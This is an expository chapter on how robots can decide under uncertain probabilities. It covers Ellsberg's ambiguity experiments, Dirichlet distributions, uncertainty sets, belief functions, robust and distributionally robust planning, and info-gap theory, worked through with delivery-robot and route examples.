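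One school of thought holds that the distinction between risk and Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty doesn't matter for decisions. If a person's bets are consistent enough, an observer can work out probabilities from them and treat the uncertainty as ordinary risk. Daniel Ellsberg tested this idea with two urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Players win $100 if they draw the colour they bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred the urn with the known mix. No probabilities fit these choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

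In a second test, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but when yellow is added to both bets, they prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose probability they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". Ellsberg called the factor behind these choices *ambiguity*, which depends on how much information a person has and how reliable and consistent that information is.

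Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, but Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, reports that later experiments found the same tendency. There are exceptions, such as a tendency to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten colours instead of two. A common human preference also does not settle how a robot ought to choose. Ellsberg points out that Knight himself thought a person who did not know the ratio would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

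### A distribution, a set or a bound

Suppose that a delivery robot has either a sound tyre, which slips on 5% of moves, or a worn one, which slips on 35%. The designer doesn't know which. One option is to put a probability distribution over the models themselves and average:

probability of an event = sum, over all models, of (weight of the model × probability of the event under that model)

With equal weights, the probability of a slip on the next move is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 20%.

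If the slip probability could be anything between 0 and 1, the usual choice is a *Dirichlet distribution*. For outcomes with unknown probabilities θ₁ to θ_K, it has one positive parameter α for each outcome:

density proportional to θ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × θ_K^(α_K − 1), with the average of θ_k equal to α_k ÷ (α₁ + … + α_K)

The two parameters of a beta distribution work like counts, and each new observation adds 1 to one of them. Counts of 1 slip and 4 clean moves give an average slip probability of 20%, and so do counts of 100 and 400. One more slip raises the first estimate to 33% but the second to only 20.2%, so the average alone doesn't show how much a new observation should change the estimate.

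A distribution over models cannot express having no opinion about them. Even the flat Dirichlet distribution, with both parameters at 1, gives a 10% probability that the tyre slips on fewer than 10% of moves, and only a 7% probability that the robot has a better than even chance of making ten clean moves in a row. If the designer had instead spread the probability evenly over the chance of ten clean moves, the second figure would be 50%, about seven times as high, though both choices look neutral. The position paper *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues for sets of probabilities, partly because using a prior forces people to make such choices without evidence. It accepts that priors over priors can represent this kind of ignorance, but objects to the amount of computation they need in large problems.

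An *uncertainty set* lists the models that the designer considers possible and gives them no weights. Each event then has two probabilities:

lower probability = the smallest that any model in the set gives; upper probability = the largest

For the next move, the chance of a slip is between 5% and 35%. The limits on different outcomes interact because the probabilities in every model in the set must add up to 1. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one place with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the second probability is at most 0.4, the first must be at least 0.6.

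Engineers can derive such a set from data. If a robot slips on 20 of 100 trial moves, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 200), or 13.6 percentage points, at 95% confidence, so the interval for the chance of slipping is about 6% to 34%. Badings and colleagues describe this bound as very conservative in practice, and an exact calculation gives a narrower interval of about 13% to 29%. Like any estimate from past data, both intervals assume that the chance of slipping stays the same.

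A set doesn't rank its members by plausibility, so a slip probability of 35% counts as much as one of 20%. This can lead to odd choices. If the set for Ellsberg's unknown urn includes every possible mix, a player who goes by the worst case will prefer an urn with 1 black ball in 100 over the unknown one when betting on black. Hill also describes the objection that two people with the same evidence may choose sets of different sizes because one of them is more cautious. If an engineer raises the upper limit on slipping from 35% to 50% after a fall, nobody can tell from the new set whether the engineer has learned something about tyres or has become more careful. That matters when one team measures the tyres and another decides how much risk is acceptable.

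A *belief function* sits between a distribution and a set. It gives probability, here called mass, to groups of outcomes as well as to single ones:

belief in A = total mass of the groups that lie entirely within A

plausibility of A = total mass of the groups that share at least one outcome with A

A belief function can represent Ellsberg's second urn exactly. Red has a mass of 1/3, and the group "black or yellow" has a mass of 2/3, with no information about how to divide it between the two colors. Belief in black is therefore 0, and its plausibility is 2/3. A player who ranks bets by belief prefers red (1/3) to black (0), and "black or yellow" (2/3) to "red or yellow" (1/3), which is the pattern Ellsberg found. But like a set, a belief function doesn't indicate which outcome in an undivided group is more likely, in this case black or yellow.

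The third option is a bare bound, with no probabilities at all:

next position = present position + commanded move + error, where the size of the error is at most b

If each move is off by at most b, the total error after n moves is at most n × b. With a limit of 10 cm per move, the robot is within 1 m of its expected position after ten moves. If the designer had instead assumed independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the standard deviation after ten moves would be only 32 cm. The bound is wider because it also holds when the moves share an error, such as a worn tyre that shortens all ten by the same amount. The hidden sensor offset in the filter example was a shared error of this kind.

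However, the planner must keep a full metre clear even if an error that large almost never happens. The bound guarantees that a collision is impossible only as long as it holds, and a single error of 11 cm violates it. Because a bound does not specify how likely any error is, it cannot be used to show that the probability of a collision is below 1%.

### One move or ten

Second-order uncertainty makes no difference to a one-off move if the robot maximises expected utility, meaning the average payoff weighted by probability. Suppose a clean move gains 3 points and a slip loses 10. If the slip probability is known to be 20%, the move is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10, or 0.4 points. If the tyre is equally likely to be sound or worn, and the slip probability averages 20% across those two conditions, the move is still worth 0.4 points, so the robot would go ahead in both cases.

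If each of ten moves has an independent 20% chance of a slip, the chance of no slips is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the robot instead has an unknown tyre, equally likely to be good (a 5% chance of slipping on each move) or worn (35%), the chance of no slips is the average of 0.95¹⁰ (60%) and 0.65¹⁰ (1.3%), or about 31%. The expected number of slips is two in both cases, but the unknown tyre makes slips cluster because the robot uses the same tyre for all ten moves. After a slip on the first move, the robot should suspect a worn tyre, and the probability of slipping on the next move rises from 20% to 31%. If somebody fitted a randomly chosen tyre before every move, the slips would be independent and the chance of ten clean moves would fall back to 11%.

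| How the designer describes the tyre | Slip on the next move | No slip in ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, independent each time | 20% | 11% |
| 5% or 35%, equally likely | 20% | 31% |
| Between 5% and 35%, no weights | 5% to 35% | 1.3% to 60% |
| May or may not slip, no probabilities | possible | possible |

The simple 20% model can overestimate or underestimate risk, depending on the task. If the robot is carrying a full bowl of soup and any slip spills it, the model gives an 89% risk of a spill, but the actual risk is 69%. If the robot can recover from four slips but not from five, the model gives a 3.3% risk of failure, but the actual risk is 12%. Replacing an uncertain probability with its average is therefore not reliably safe.

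The urns work the same way. Hill notes that a Bayesian can describe the difference between them, for instance through beliefs about their contents, but argues that it doesn't affect the Bayesian's choices. That is right for a single draw, but not if the prize requires ten reds in a row, with each ball going back into the urn. The known urn then gives about a 0.1% chance of winning. If every mix is equally likely, the unknown urn gives about 9.5%, so even a strict expected-utility player should choose it.

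A second reason to keep the two tyres separate is that the robot can then learn which one it probably has. Suppose it may use a wet ramp only if it has a better than even chance of making ten clean moves, and must otherwise take a long detour. Its chance is 31%, so it takes the detour. But it could first make five practice moves on level ground. If none of them slips, which happens 44% of the time, the probability that the tyre is sound rises from 50% to 87%, and the chance of ten clean moves rises to 52%, so the robot may use the ramp. A robot with a fixed slip probability of 20% would still compute 11% however many clean practice moves it made, so it would have no reason to practise.

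Second-order uncertainty can also change a single move if the robot's designer wants it to avoid ambiguity, as most of Ellsberg's players did. A robot that judges the interval by its worst case, 35%, values the move at −1.55 points and stays where it is. There are several decision rules for sets of probabilities, and whether this caution is sensible depends on the rule.

With an uncertainty set, the designer must also decide whether one slip probability holds throughout or whether it may change from move to move. Badings and colleagues distinguish these two readings, which can give different answers for the same interval. The chance of slipping on the first move but not the second is between 5% and 23% if the probability is fixed, and between 3% and 33% if it can change. Efficient planning methods also usually assume that the probabilities for each place and action vary independently, and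 without that assumption the problem becomes computationally hard. A shared cause such as a worn tyre violates the assumption, because it raises the slip probability everywhere at once. A planner can still use an efficient method, but it then guards against combinations that cannot occur, such as a tyre that is worn in one corridor and sound in the next.

### Why stop at the second order?

The 50% weight on each tyre is itself a guess. If the designer should doubt the slip probability, it seems they should also doubt the weight, then their doubt about the weight, and so on with no natural end.

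For one robot with one tyre, however, a third level does not change the predictions. Suppose the tyre came from a batch in which either 30% or 70% of tyres are worn, with equal probability. The probability that this tyre is worn is still 50%, and the chance of ten clean moves is still 31%. The third level matters when several robots have tyres from the same batch. The probability that two of them both have worn tyres is then 29% instead of 25%, and slips by one robot are evidence about the other's tyre. A designer therefore has a reason to add a level only when the model does not yet describe something shared, such as a tyre used for many moves or a batch that supplied many tyres.

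A set of probabilities doesn't assign weights to its members, and Ellsberg gives a reason for treating ambiguity this way. If a person could express doubt about the evidence as further probabilities, those would merge into the final estimate and the doubt would no longer be visible. But sets lead to a regress of their own, because an upper limit of 35% is as exact as the probability it replaces and can itself be uncertain. A designer who is unsure which of two sets to use can combine them, but the robot will then act more cautiously. In practice, it makes sense to vary the limits and check whether the robot's decisions change.

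Neither answer protects against a mistake that all the levels share. Every level of the tyre model assumes that slips depend on the tyre, so adding more levels of probability over tyres will not help if the robot crosses a patch of oil.

### When a network estimates its own ignorance

Counting slips works because the robot can observe the same tyre many times. A camera almost never delivers the same image twice, so the robot can't collect counts for each image. Some researchers have instead trained neural networks to output a Dirichlet distribution for each image, hoping it would be narrow for familiar scenes and broad for strange ones. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that a common way of training these networks rewards false certainty.

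This method scores a network by drawing probabilities from its second-order distribution, comparing each with the label and averaging the losses. If a coin has landed heads once and tails once, a flat distribution over its probability of heads is a reasonable output, and its average squared error is 1/3. A distribution that puts all its weight on 50% has an average squared error of 1/4. Training therefore favours complete certainty, whether the coin has been tossed twice or two million times. This happens with the usual loss functions because, by Jensen's inequality, the loss at the average probability is never greater than the average of the losses.

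A common remedy adds a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution, but the strength of the penalty then largely determines the reported uncertainty. In simulations by Bengs and colleagues, a very weak penalty still produced complete certainty after ten tosses. None of the stronger penalties worked for every coin. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, a penalty weight of 0.5 gave almost exactly the same spread as Bayes' rule with a flat prior. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the same weight gave more than twice the proper spread. A weight of 0.1 suited that coin but gave less than half the proper spread for the fair one. An engineer would therefore have to know the probability the network is supposed to learn in order to choose the right weight.

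The theorems cover only two families of loss function, and for the penalised family they leave open a possible middle range of weights. They do not affect ordinary Bayesian updating, where a single prior covers all the data and its influence fades as the counts grow. A better loss function may not remove a deeper difficulty, which is that the training labels do not show how ignorant the network ought to be. The position paper by Manchingal and colleagues repeats the criticism of Dirichlet networks and adds that some of them need examples of unfamiliar data during training, which engineers may not have. It recommends predicting sets instead, which some of the same researchers have tried on a car.

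### A racing car that slows down when unsure

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) uses a driverless car from a student racing competition in which coloured cones mark the track. From a camera image, a neural network classifies the road ahead as one of seven layouts: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to either side. The network is a *random-set network*, which outputs a belief function, so it can put mass on a group such as "medium left or hard left" without dividing that mass between the two.

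The researchers compared it with an ordinary image network and a Bayesian one. They trained all three on images from the team's test runs and tested them on 184 other images.

| Network | Accuracy with seven layouts | Accuracy with three (straight, left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Random-set | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian | 56.5% | 82.6% |

With seven layouts, the random-set network led the ordinary one by 14 images, which is encouraging but small enough that luck could explain part of it. Its uncertainty also rose more clearly than that of the other two on 268 deliberately confusing images, which had fallen cones, random cones or ambiguous turns.

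The researchers then used this uncertainty to set the car's speed. They measured it by entropy, which is zero when one layout is certain and 2.81 bits when all seven are equally likely. Below 2.2 bits, the car kept its planned speed. Above that, it slowed in steps to 90%, 80% and 60% of that speed, and at 2.6 bits it cut the throttle. On a regular track, the car ran close to its planned speed for about 35 seconds and then slowed in the tighter sections, at times almost to a stop. On a track with random and fallen cones, it stayed slow for long stretches.

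The car responded to confusing surroundings, but the test does not show that it became safer. The researchers let only the random-set network control the speed, tested it on one track of each kind, and did not compare crashes or lap times. The thresholds are also lenient. The car did not slow down until entropy passed 2.2 bits, which is what the network would have if it were split evenly among four or five of the seven layouts. When the network mistook a hard right turn for an easy left, its average entropy was 2.31 bits, at which the car would still run at 80% of the requested speed.

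We also learn little from the experiment about the value of belief functions for control. To analyse the network's errors, the researchers divide each group's mass equally among its members and then calculate entropy. For Ellsberg's second urn, that division gives red, black and yellow one third each, the same as if the urn were known to hold 30 balls of each colour. If the speed control used the same entropy, as seems likely, it could not distinguish known even odds from ignorance. The benefit would then have to come from better ordinary probabilities, which another kind of network might also produce.

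### Outcomes that are not on the list

A random-set network can express complete ignorance about which of the seven layouts lies ahead by putting all its mass on the group of seven, but it can't assign any mass to there being no track ahead. A Dirichlet distribution has one parameter for each listed outcome and none for anything else. Uncertainty sets usually have the same limitation. Badings and colleagues note that most methods for solving them assume the designer knows which transitions are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. A bare bound allows any error up to its limit, including errors nobody thought of, but it still assumes that the robot moves roughly as commanded.

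If the delivery robot's wheel comes off, its next move is neither a slip nor a clean move. The designer could add an outcome called "something else" and give it a 1% probability, which would keep the robot from treating such events as impossible. But planning would also require an estimate of where the robot ends up afterward, which the label doesn't specify.

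## Choosing actions that hold up across many possible models

A controller can be optimal for the noise its designer assumed and still fail when the model is slightly wrong. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, a standard design, steers a system using a Kalman filter's estimate of its state and minimizes a weighted average of squared errors and squared control effort. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this design guarantees no safety margin, so even a small model error can make some LQG controllers fail.

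One such margin concerns the strength of the motors. If a motor pushes harder than the model assumes, each correction overshoots, and beyond some point the overshoots grow instead of dying out. A controller of this kind that knows the exact state stays stable even if the motor delivers only half the assumed force. But Doyle constructed a simple system in which the version with a Kalman filter becomes unstable whenever

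actual force ÷ assumed force > 1 + 1 ÷ (d × f), where d = 2 + √(4 + system noise) and f = 2 + √(4 + penalty on errors)

The two settings are the ratio of system noise to sensor noise and the ratio of the penalty on errors to the penalty on effort. When both are 1, a motor 5.6% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable, and when both are 10,000, 0.01% is enough. The system therefore tolerates less motor error as the designer assumes more system noise, which engineers had often done as a precaution. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a version of the example that tolerates a motor at most 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker than assumed.

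Doyle showed that no margin holds for all LQG controllers, but an individual controller can still have one. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates how much model error a given design tolerates, which depends on the system. Engineers therefore have to check each design, as Doyle concluded.

This kind of fragility also led engineers to develop robust control. Loop transfer recovery adds fictitious noise at a carefully chosen point in the model, so that the controller regains some of the stability margin it would have if it knew the exact state. H-infinity control limits the largest factor by which the system can amplify any disturbance, rather than the average effect of the assumed noise. Mu analysis looks for the smallest model error of specified kinds that would make the system unstable. All three methods account for errors in the model, and a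 robot can do the same when choosing between actions.

### Five rules for choosing a route

Suppose the delivery robot can reach an office by two routes. The short one crosses a polished floor and carries a penalty of 5, plus 100 if the robot slips. The long one is carpeted all the way and always carries a penalty of 20. The designer's best estimate of the slip probability is 0.1, but the true value may be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35. The short route's average penalty is 5 + 100 × the slip probability, so the two routes are equally good when that probability is 0.15.

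A robot that minimises expected cost uses only the estimate of 0.1. This gives the short route an expected cost of 15, so the robot takes it.

A robot that plans for the worst case compares each route's highest expected cost across the models in the set. That is 40 for the short route and 20 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route.

Under *minimax regret*, the robot considers how much it could lose by not knowing the true slip probability. If it takes the short route and the probability is 0.35, it loses 20 compared with the long route. If it takes the long route and the probability is 0.05, it loses 10 compared with the short route. It takes the long route because the possible regret is smaller.

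The *Hurwicz rule* scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With a weight w on the worst case, the short route scores 40w + 10(1 − w), or 10 + 30w, which is below 20 if w is less than one third.

Ben-Haim, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), starts from a requirement instead of a range. He uses the term *info-gap robustness* for how wrong the estimate can be before an option fails to meet that requirement. If the expected cost must not exceed 20, the short route is acceptable up to a slip probability of 0.15, so the estimate can be too low by 0.05. The long route is acceptable whatever the floor is like, so it is more robust. If the limit is 18, the long route always exceeds it, while the short route is acceptable up to 0.13. Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal and considers it sensible for the choice to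 depend on what the decision maker needs.

| Rule | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Short | An estimate above 0.15 |
| Worst case | Long | An upper limit below 0.15 |
| Minimax regret | Long | A range whose midpoint is below 0.15 |
| Hurwicz | Short if the worst case has less than a third of the weight | A different weight |
| Info-gap with a cost limit of 20 | Long | A cost limit between 15 and 20 |

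The choice of rule also affects what the robot learns. A worst-case robot takes the long route and never tests the polished floor, so it will keep avoiding that floor even if the slip probability is really 0.05 and each detour wastes 10. A hundred trips on the short route would produce about 5 slips at that probability and about 35 at 0.35, which is easily enough to tell the two apart. Badings and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often plans for the *best* model in the set to explore. That makes sense in a simulator, or if a slip only causes a delay of a few minutes, but not if the robot might fall on someone.

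### Planning many moves against the worst case

A robot usually has to plan a sequence of moves, and the worst-case rule then leads to the *robust Markov decision process*, in which each action has a set of possible outcome probabilities. Suilen (2026), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives its central equation, a version of what mathematicians call the Bellman equation:

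value of a state = the largest, over all actions, of (reward now + discount × the lowest average value of the next state under any model in the set)

The inner minimum is the only difference from ordinary planning in known states. Suilen describes the calculation as a game in which the robot chooses the actions and an adversary, who need not be real, chooses the probabilities. A plan does at least as well under every model in the set as it does against this adversary.

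Finding the inner minimum is easy if the set is defined by an interval for each outcome's probability. Suppose a move has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 of succeeding, 0.05 and 0.3 of ending in a slip, and 0.01 and 0.1 of ending in a fall. The planner first gives every outcome its lower limit, which leaves 0.34 to distribute. It then raises the worst outcome, a fall, to 0.1 and the next worst, a slip, to 0.3. This uses up the remaining probability, so success stays at 0.6.

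The planner finds the values by starting with a rough guess for every state and applying the equation repeatedly. With a discount of 0.9, each pass reduces the largest error to at most 90% of its previous size, so after 50 passes the largest error is at most about 0.5% of what it was at the start.

This method finds the worst case for each state and action separately, and the results can be combined only if the set allows every combination of them. Researchers call this independence *rectangularity*. Without it, the problem is computationally hard, as *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also notes. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that the repeated updates also lose the property that makes their errors shrink.

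Guarding against impossible combinations can change the robot's choice. Suppose the short route has two stretches, a slip on either costs 30, and a cleaner has just mopped one of them. The slip probability is 0.35 on the wet stretch and 0.05 on the dry one. Whichever stretch is wet, the route costs 5 + 30 × 0.4, or 17, which is less than the long route's 20. But a planner that considers the worst case for each stretch separately assumes both are wet, calculates a cost of 26, and chooses the long route.

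A worn tyre makes slipping more likely on both stretches, so the worst case really is 0.35 on each and this problem does not arise. Assuming independence overstates the risk when a condition that is bad in one place is good in another, such as a wind that pushes a drone off course on the way out and helps it on the way back.

Another drawback applies even in the tyre example. Suilen notes that when the sets are independent and the robot knows its state, its best plan needs no memory, and it makes no difference whether the adversary chooses the probabilities once or again at every step. Such a plan ignores the robot's record of slips, so after a thousand moves without a slip, the robot still plans for a slip probability of 0.35 unless its designer narrows the set.

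Researchers have looked for sets that are less cautious but still manageable. The lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, cover several. One is the "lightning does not strike twice" set, which limits how many of the probabilities can depart from their normal values. A limit of one departure would fit the mopped floor. Another approach, the r-rectangular set, ties the probabilities in different places to a few shared factors. Researchers introduced it to make plans less cautious, but *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) found that a planner can solve a problem that uses this set by solving an enlarged problem with independent sets. That makes the calculation easier, but the worst case is no milder than in the enlarged problem.

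### How large should the set be?

A designer who has data can build the set around them. *Distributionally robust optimisation* starts from the distribution in the data and plans for the worst distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) uses a simple formula for costs that depend linearly on the uncertain quantity, in its case the price of electricity:

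worst expected cost = expected cost under the data + radius × sensitivity of the cost

For the two routes, we count a clean trip as 0 and a slip as 1. If the robot slipped on 10 of 100 recorded trips, the short route has an expected cost of 15 and a sensitivity of 100. Its worst expected cost is therefore 15 + 100 × radius, and the robot takes the long route if the radius is more than 0.05.

A Wasserstein set can include outcomes that never appeared in the data. If a robot has never overshot its target by more than 10 cm, a radius of 1 cm still allows 2% of its moves to go 50 cm farther than recorded, because 2% of 50 cm is 1 cm. A set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in its usual form, allows only changes to the probabilities of outcomes already in the data.

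One way to choose the radius is to make it large enough that the set contains the true distribution with high probability, as *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) does. For 100 trips, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is again 0.136, so the short route could cost 28.6 and the robot avoids it. With the same proportion of slips, the robot would need about 740 recorded trips to reduce the radius to 0.05. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) mentions more adaptive alternatives, such as bootstrapping, which resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies, and validation, which tries several radii on held-back data. The power-plant study similarly compares four radii. In control engineering, the designer typically sets the radius as a constant, according to *Data-Driven Distributionally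 Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024).

However, both the data-based radius and validation protect the robot only against the kinds of variation already in its data. After 100,000 trips on a dry floor, the radius from Hoeffding's inequality would be about 0.004, and the set would exclude a wet floor by a wider margin than it did after 100 trips. The method is meant to prevent overconfidence, but here it would make the robot overconfident, as the Kalman filter did. A fixed radius doesn't shrink as data accumulates, which is a good reason to keep a minimum radius however much data the robot has, although the designer can't determine that minimum from the data.

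The robot's data can also become unrepresentative when its controller changes, because the new controller takes it to places and speeds that the old one avoided. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* therefore lets both the centre and the radius of the set depend on the planned behaviour, which makes the optimisation harder. The method also finds one worst distribution for the cost and another for the safety constraints. Only one distribution can be true, so this adds caution, much as independent sets do.

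### One hidden model that stays the same

A robot that can't observe its state directly needs memory, so it matters whether the adversary can change the model as the robot moves. Suilen uses the term *stickiness* for how long the adversary's choices last and reports a proof that problems that differ only in stickiness can have different best values. Letting the adversary choose again at every step gives a safe but pessimistic lower bound. If one unknown model holds throughout, the robot can work out which one it is in and adapt.

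*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies this second kind of problem. A *hidden-model POMDP* is a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the true model, but the robot doesn't know which. The aim is to find a controller whose performance in the worst model on the list is as good as possible.

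In the paper's introductory example, a robot must get past an obstacle that stands in one of three places. The robot can't observe its own position but can detect whether the obstacle is in its row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller optimised for one obstacle position averages at least one collision in at least one of the other two. The robust controller needs only two memory states, which it uses to work out where the obstacle is, and its chance of a collision is at most about 2% in any of the three positions.

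The algorithm, called RFPG, first finds the model in which the current controller does worst. It uses a verification tool that merges the parts many models share, so it doesn't have to check each model separately. It then makes ten small updates to improve the controller in that model, finds the new worst case, and repeats. Improving the controller in one model can make it worse in another, so RFPG keeps the best controller it has found so far, which isn't guaranteed to be the best possible.

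Galesloot and colleagues compared RFPG with four baselines, which combined either an existing POMDP solver or ordinary gradient ascent with one of two ways of handling the list of models. The first was to optimise a controller for each model separately and keep the one with the best worst-case performance. The second was to combine the models into a single problem with a uniform prior, treating all of them as equally likely. The baselines couldn't handle the full lists, so they worked from random samples of ten models. The table gives the best baseline's score in each case, averaged over ten samples. Higher is better. In the first column of scores, 1 is the score of RFPG working from the same ten models. In the other two, 1 is the score of RFPG working from the full list.

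| Benchmark | Models in the full list | Best baseline, worst of its ten models | Best baseline, worst of the full list | Ten-model RFPG, worst of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (small) | 81 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (large) | about 12,000 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
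| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

RFPG does best on the longest lists, but part of its advantage there comes from using all the models. When it was limited to the same ten models as the baselines, its lead on the full list was large only in Avoid and DPM. It led by 3 to 5 points in three other benchmarks and lost to a baseline in Network. In Avoid, RFPG did better with ten models than with all 1,600, possibly because checking the longer list used up much of its one-hour limit.

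Choosing a model at random, instead of searching for the worst one, resembles the common practice of training robots in randomly varied simulations. In Network, random choice worked almost as well as the search. In DPM, it gave much worse and very erratic results, as we might expect if the hardest models are a small part of a long list and random choice seldom finds them.

All the benchmarks are simulations with a finite number of states. In Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Maris Galesloot, the paper's first author, says that real-world use will require methods for continuous problems. The existing methods also have uneven results. Suilen reports that another robust planner, based on a recurrent neural network, had a median worst-case cost of 103 in an aircraft-avoidance task, compared with 116 for an earlier optimisation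 method. In an interception task, the network's median was 48, while the earlier method's best result was 32.

### Giving the best case some weight

A very wide set can make the worst-case rule useless, because all actions may then have the same terrible worst case. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, built a planner that can use the Hurwicz rule instead. It is called AAGS, for ambiguity attitude graph search, and it plans while the robot is operating by trying out actions in a simulator. Because it has time for only a few trials, it represents what they show with belief functions, which can leave some of the probability undivided among several outcomes. It then computes

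value of a state = the largest, over all actions, of ((1 − α) × lowest expected value + α × highest expected value)

The setting α is the robot's *ambiguity attitude*. At 0 the robot assumes the worst case, and at 1 it assumes the best. Of the two routes, it would take the short one if α were above two thirds.

Beard and colleagues tested AAGS on a simulated sailing boat with a broken rudder. The boat had to reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid with damaging reefs along its edges, and at each step the wind in every cell had a 10% chance of shifting by 45 degrees. With so many possible wind patterns, the planner almost never encountered the same situation twice. The researchers compared AAGS with UCT, a widely used planner that averages over simulated futures, and GBOP, a robust planner that uses confidence intervals. The comparison covered 500 random combinations of start and goal, and each planner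 had 500 simulator samples.

GBOP often got stuck in the reefs, even though it planned for the worst case. Beard and colleagues suspect that its intervals were too uninformative in an environment with so many possible outcomes. UCT and the worst-case version of AAGS almost completely avoided the reefs, but AAGS earned less reward. With a moderate α, AAGS earned up to about 10% more than UCT, but at an α of 1 it took unnecessary risks and did worse.

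The 10% gain comes from the best of several settings on one simulated task, so a designer who had to choose α beforehand might not achieve it. The experiment also does not test what happens when the model is wrong. The planner was uncertain because it had too few samples from the simulator, which exactly matched the world in which the boat sailed. If the real winds had shifted more often than the simulated ones, more samples would have made AAGS more certain of the wrong probabilities.

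### The set is still an assumption

The main objection to all of these methods is that they depend on a set of models that somebody has chosen. If the designer had put the upper limit on the slip probability at 0.12 instead of 0.35, the robot planning for the worst case would have taken the short route, with a guaranteed expected cost of at most 17. On a floor with spilled oil and a slip probability of 0.5, the expected cost would be 55. The designer could widen the set, but if it covers every possibility, the robot may not move at all.

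Listing more dangers can even make the choice worse, because a worst-case planner tends to favour options whose dangers nobody has listed. The designer thought about slipping on the short route but assumed that the long route always costs 20. Suppose the long route has a door that is sometimes locked, and a robot that finds it locked has to turn back, at a total cost of 60. If nobody knows how often this happens, the worst case for the long route is 60, and the robot should take the short one. It avoids the short route only because the designer considered that route's dangers more carefully.

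The objection is serious, but it applies even more strongly to ordinary planning, which uses a set of only one model. A set can also cover causes the designer never thought of, if it describes their effects. An upper limit of 0.35 on the probability of slipping covers water, dust and a worn tyre, as long as none of them pushes the probability higher. A controller that tolerates a 30% loss of motor force will also cope with a weak battery or a stiff gear that reduces the force by up to that much. Designers do better to bound what can happen to the robot than to list the possible causes, although no bound on slipping would have covered the locked door.

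Info-gap theory tries to avoid setting a limit in advance on how wrong a model could be. Ben-Haim argues that worst-case analysis is useful when the analyst can identify a meaningful worst case, but that people often can't tell the unlikely from the impossible. They can still calculate how large the model's error could get before a decision led to unacceptable results.

One of the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich's two objections is that info-gap robustness is worst-case analysis under another name. The two-route example supports him on the mathematics. The short route's robustness of 0.05 is also the radius at which the worst-case robot switched to the long route. Info-gap computes the radius from a given cost limit, which reverses the worst-case method's calculation of cost from a given radius.

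Sniedovich also objects that the method measures robustness outward from an estimate that, under severe uncertainty, may be far from the truth. Suppose a second robot slows down when it notices that it is slipping. It meets the cost limit of 20 at low slip probabilities, and also at high ones because it notices quickly. It fails between 0.14 and 0.18, where slips are frequent enough to push the cost over the limit but too rare for it to react in time. Its robustness around the estimate of 0.1 is 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the first robot, so info-gap ranks the first higher. But between 0.05 and 0.35, the second robot is acceptable over 26 of the 30 percentage points and the first over only 10.

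Ben-Haim replies that low robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while high robustness justifies it over a wide range, and that the analyst must judge which is the case. He also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. This is easy to confirm when one option's outcome is certain, as with the long route. If the cost limit is 20 or more, the long route is sure to succeed. If the limit is lower, the long route is sure to fail, so the short route is at least as likely to succeed. This argument doesn't require knowing the probability of a slip. Ben-Haim accepts that greater robustness does not always mean a greater chance of success, and the example of the robot that slows down shows how the two can differ.

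His reply works better for a person than for a robot. An analyst who sees a robustness of 0.05 can ask whether an error that large is plausible on this floor. A robot acting alone needs a threshold for sufficient robustness, and choosing that threshold requires the same judgement about plausible errors as choosing a set. The calculation still helps the robot's designer, because judging whether the slip probability could exceed 0.15 is much easier than saying exactly how high it could go.

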